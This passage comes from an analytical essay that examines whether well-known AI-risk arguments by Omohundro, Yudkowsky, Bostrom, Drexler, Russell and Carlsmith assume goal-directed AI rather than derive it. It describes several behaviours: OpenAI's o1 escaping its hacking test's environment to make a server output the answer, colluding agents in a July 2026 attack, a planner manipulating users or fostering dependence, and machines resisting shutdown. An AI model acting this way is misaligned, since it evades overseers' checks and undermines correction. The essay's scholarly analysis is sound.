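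Taken literally, the second part is wrong. By Karnofsky's own account, the program scores each route it considers by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, so it does maximize something. But it scores only the routes, and doesn't choose its display to maximize anything about the driver. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes and the coast road takes 45, and a driver takes the coast road half the time whatever the program recommends. With an accurate display, the average journey takes 37.5 minutes. A false warning that the coast road is closed would cut this to 30. A system that chose its display to minimize the driver's travel time would show the false warning. Google Maps doesn't, because it compares only routes and not the effects of different displays.

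Karnofsky thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what people can). A tool that needed more data could report that and explain why, and people could decide whether to collect it. He complained that the Singularity Institute had never argued against this possibility, and that a central utility function "seems to be simply assumed". He was accusing the institute of leaving out a premise, which is a milder charge than equivocation.

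Karnofsky did find one attempt at an argument. Yudkowsky had written that even a machine that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to pick good answers out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky called the passage vague. It gives a good reason to expect a directed search inside the machine, but Google Maps also picks one route out of a vast number without steering anything outside itself. If "goals" means the target of a computation in this passage and an aim in the world later on, this is the same equivocation as the one on "agent".

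Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) does not rest on that passage, and Yudkowsky never argues in the reply that Google Maps is an agent because a utility function fits it. He writes about what he calls a planning oracle, a machine that plans better than any human but only reports its plans. Karnofsky had sketched one in a few lines of code that work out what the user wants, predict the outcome of every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky picks out four parts that Karnofsky names but does not explain: understanding the user's wishes, modelling the world, finding good plans without checking every possible one, and explaining a plan to a person.

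Explaining the recommendations causes the most trouble. A machine might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human can check how the protein will fold. Engineers could tell it to choose explanations that "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". But it would then be comparing displays by their effects on someone's mind, as well as comparing routes. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of how this could go wrong, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine predicts that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

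This argument concludes that a planning machine would steer people, and it doesn't rely on any definition of an agent. It does need the disputable premise that a useful planner must optimize how people respond to what it tells them. Engineers could have the machine choose plans by one standard and describe them by a fixed procedure, as a map program draws every route the same way. The descriptions might be hard to follow, but nothing would select them for their effect on the reader.

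Yudkowsky also doubts that a very capable planner could be as simple as a route finder. It took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. A machine that did better than people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that doesn't improve itself.

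Yudkowsky disputes the idea that tools are the natural form of software by listing programs that act without asking anyone. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. These are agents by Karnofsky's definition, because they carry out actions instead of displaying them. They needn't be agents in the sense of pursuing goals, since a fuel controller has about as much of a goal as a thermostat. Yudkowsky uses the list only to show that people often don't want to approve every step, and it is good evidence for that. He doesn't make the slide here, though a reader would if they took the list as evidence that software naturally pursues goals.

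He also explains why the institute hadn't discussed tools earlier. Many people had each proposed a different "obvious" solution to AI risk, and hardly any had proposed this one. Even Russell and Norvig's textbook, he notes, spends three and a half pages on AI risk without mentioning tools. This is a reasonable excuse, but it doesn't supply the missing premise.

*Tools versus agents*, a follow-up essay, describes how a machine with no preferences could still make people dependent on it. A plan usually works better if the machine that made it also oversees it, so the machine will tend to rank plans that include its oversight highest. If a plan for running a hospital has a 70% chance of success on its own and an 80% chance if the managers consult the machine every day, the machine will recommend daily consultations, and after a few years the hospital may be unable to manage without them. This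 argument also works on the goal-pursuit reading, but the lasting aim belongs to the plan together with the people who follow it.

### Bostrom and the mind-shaped slot

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. The definition does not mention goals. He later argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and he repeats his instrumental convergence thesis. Both claims are about agents with final goals. In chapter 8 he combines the two claims and concludes that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals" and would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit.

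The subject changes from an intellect in the definition to an agent with goals in the conclusion. Bostrom does say that by intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Such reasoning needs an end, but a user can supply one for a single question, as a driver does for a route finder. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the first superintelligence will have ends of its own, which Bostrom doesn't state at that point in the book.

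He addresses this two chapters later, when he discusses tools. Software that searches widely enough may find a solution that works in a way nobody intended. If it also manages its own search intelligently, he argues, it may come to seem "less like a mere tool and more like an agent", for instance by planning to get more computing power. The argument is short and conditional, but it addresses the missing premise. The eighth chapter is therefore loosely written and needs the qualification "if the first superintelligence is an agent with final goals".

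Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests how such a premise could go unnoticed. Models of rational agents began as idealized models of human decision-makers. Researchers removed the human values and limitations but kept the role that a mind has in guiding a person's decisions. Drexler calls what remains "an inherently mind-shaped slot", and people then imagine AI as whatever fills it. He quotes Bostrom's advice to "reflect for a moment on the vastness of the space of possible minds", which Bostrom meant as a warning against imagining AI as human. Drexler thinks the warning doesn't go far enough, because minds of every kind are only a small part of the space of possible intelligent systems.

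He traces several common assumptions about AI to biology. Animals have to exist continuously, learn from their own experience and act in the world for themselves, but engineers can train an AI system on data pooled from many sources, copy it from a file, run it for one task and stop it. He also uses Bostrom's own thesis to argue against the usual conclusion. If a high level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with a small goal that takes a minute to achieve, such as translating a page. Survival and resources are of little use for such a goal.

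Drexler also rejects the idea that a collection of AI services would amount to one large agent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't imply it, since a system that does nothing satisfies them, and so does one that acts only once. Even if every service is rational, he writes, the whole system "need not maximize any utility function at all". For example, suppose three services vote on designs for a bridge:

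| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Speed of building | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each service has a utility function over the designs, but no such function fits the majority's choices.

The words "at all" are too strong, however. The three services together still have a policy, so some utility function over histories fits their behaviour, as one does for any policy. Drexler's claim holds for utility functions over the designs, which are the ones that would help predict what the system will build. He also has an objection that doesn't depend on utility. A client who distrusts one service can ask a competitor to criticize its proposal, and a model that treats both services as a single agent leaves this option out.

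He concedes that others have "persuasively argued" that AI development could be drawn towards mind-like superintelligence, whether or not anyone intends it, and he disputes only how much of the space of capable systems this affects. He also accepts that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, or that one could emerge unplanned. So his diagnosis explains why writers might not notice they are assuming goals, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false, and a model based on human decision-makers may fit machines that companies build to do human jobs.

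The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also bears on his view that people can keep services from colluding. He argues that fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes. The agents that carried out the attack did collude, but they weren't fixed functions in his sense, so they don't refute him. The attack does show that developers now run systems his argument doesn't cover.

### Russell and Carlsmith

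Stuart Russell co-wrote the textbook with the broad definition, but he doesn't appear to make the slide in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he relies on a narrower idea. He calls machines intelligent to the extent that "their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". Because machines "have no objectives of their own", he says, we build machines that optimize and "we feed objectives into them, and off they go". He calls this the standard model of AI. A machine told to fetch the coffee will then have a reason to avoid being switched off, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

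Russell therefore states his joining premise that people build machines that optimize the objectives they receive. This is literally true of a planner that takes an objective and searches for ways to achieve it. It is less clearly true of a neural network trained by rewards, because the rewards need not become its goal. The phrase "their objectives" can mean either the standard developers use to judge a machine or the aim that guides its choices. For trained networks, the coffee argument needs the further premise that the network has learned an aim of the relevant kind.

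Russell also thinks that a machine can pursue goals without having a reason to resist shutdown. In one of his examples, a machine is considering a plan that could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its user, with every value equally likely. If it goes ahead, the plan is worth 10 on average, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. It could also wait and let the user decide. The user will switch it off whenever the plan is worth less than 0, so the plan goes ahead 60% of the time and is then worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either alternative. This machine pursues its user's goals and has good reason to leave the off switch working, provided that the user judges the plan correctly. The danger in the coffee example comes from a fixed objective that the machine has no doubts about.

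Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) leaves the least room for equivocation. He restricts his argument to systems that are highly capable, understand the effects of gaining power, and engage in what he calls agentic planning. This means that they "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. A payroll program has no such model, and Google Maps doesn't carry out its plans. Whether people will build systems with these properties then becomes a question with its own probability. Each estimate below assumes that the earlier claims are true:

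| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
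| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who thinks narrow tools will meet most of the demand can lower the second number, for example from 80% to 40%, which reduces the total to about 2.6%. The numbers are rough personal judgements, but because they are listed separately, a reader can see how much of the conclusion depends on people building systems that pursue goals.

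### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, devotes a chapter, "Learning to Want", to the step from capable AI to AI with goals. They argue, as Soares did in 2023, that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. One of their examples is a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1. A server that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a set-up mistake. The model found a way into the system that ran the test and started the server with a command that made the server output the answer.

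The o1 example is good evidence of a goal within a task. The book's conclusion requires much more, namely a lasting preference about the world in a system powerful enough to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares fill part of the gap in their next chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", where they argue that training will produce strange preferences that nobody chose. They then argue that almost no such preferences would be best satisfied by a world that still contains free and healthy people. That is plausible for a system whose preferences cover the whole future, but much less plausible for one whose strange preferences are about how to finish its current task. The o1 example doesn't help to show which kind of system to expect.

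In a critical review published the same year, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that the book relies too heavily on a comparison with human evolution, assumes a sudden jump in what AI can do, and conflates misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. The third objection is a charge of equivocation, though on the word "misaligned". That charge is too strong, because Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would be catastrophic, but it is fair to complain that the book depends so heavily on that argument. None of the three objections is that they derived goals from a definition.

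### An argument nobody made?

These texts support a common defence, that critics are attacking an argument nobody made. Kosoy used this defence for Yudkowsky's coherence argument. Omohundro put goals into his definition of AI, Carlsmith made them a condition, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a chapter on where they come from. None of these authors says that AI will seek power because an agent function describes it.

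Shah answers that readers come away with the stronger claim anyway. He names a talk and an essay by Yudkowsky that seem to him to derive goal-directed agents from theorems about utility. His evidence about readers is anecdotal. He says an essay like his own would have been extremely useful to him about a year before he wrote it, and that others have told him it helped them.

Later descriptions of Omohundro's paper give Shah some support. Benson-Tilsen and Soares open by saying that Omohundro attributed these incentives to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". They took the phrase from his abstract but left out the sentence in his introduction that limits the claim to systems with goals. Responsible Intelligent Systems leaves out both that limit and the word "advanced". These descriptions show how easily a claim about systems with goals turns into a claim about AI in general. But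 neither replaces Omohundro's definition with the textbook's, so they aren't examples of anyone reasoning from an agent function to a desire for power.

An author who openly assumed that AI would have goals made no logical mistake, but the text is not evidence that AI will have them. Anyone who cites Omohundro's paper for that conclusion needs another reason to believe it, such as what people will pay for or how they train their systems.

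| Text | Where the goals come from | Finding | What survives repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, paper | The definition of AI | No fallacy; scope easy to miss | Capable systems with lasting goals tend to protect themselves |
| Omohundro, talk | Assumed for every system at the conference | Unstated premise; "goal" slips | The same, without the theorem provers |
| Yudkowsky, reply on tools | The need to plan and explain well | No fallacy; disputable premise | A planner that optimizes people's reactions is risky |
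| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Assumed in chapter 8, argued briefly in chapter 10 | Loose exposition | The conclusion, if the first superintelligence has final goals |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | People put objectives into machines | Premise stated for planners, incomplete for trained networks | The danger of fixed objectives in machines that optimize them |
| Carlsmith | An explicit condition, with a probability for whether people will build such systems | No slide | The whole argument, at whatever probabilities a reader accepts |
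| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training for success | No slide; large step from task goals to lasting ones | Goals within tasks; catastrophe only with further premises |
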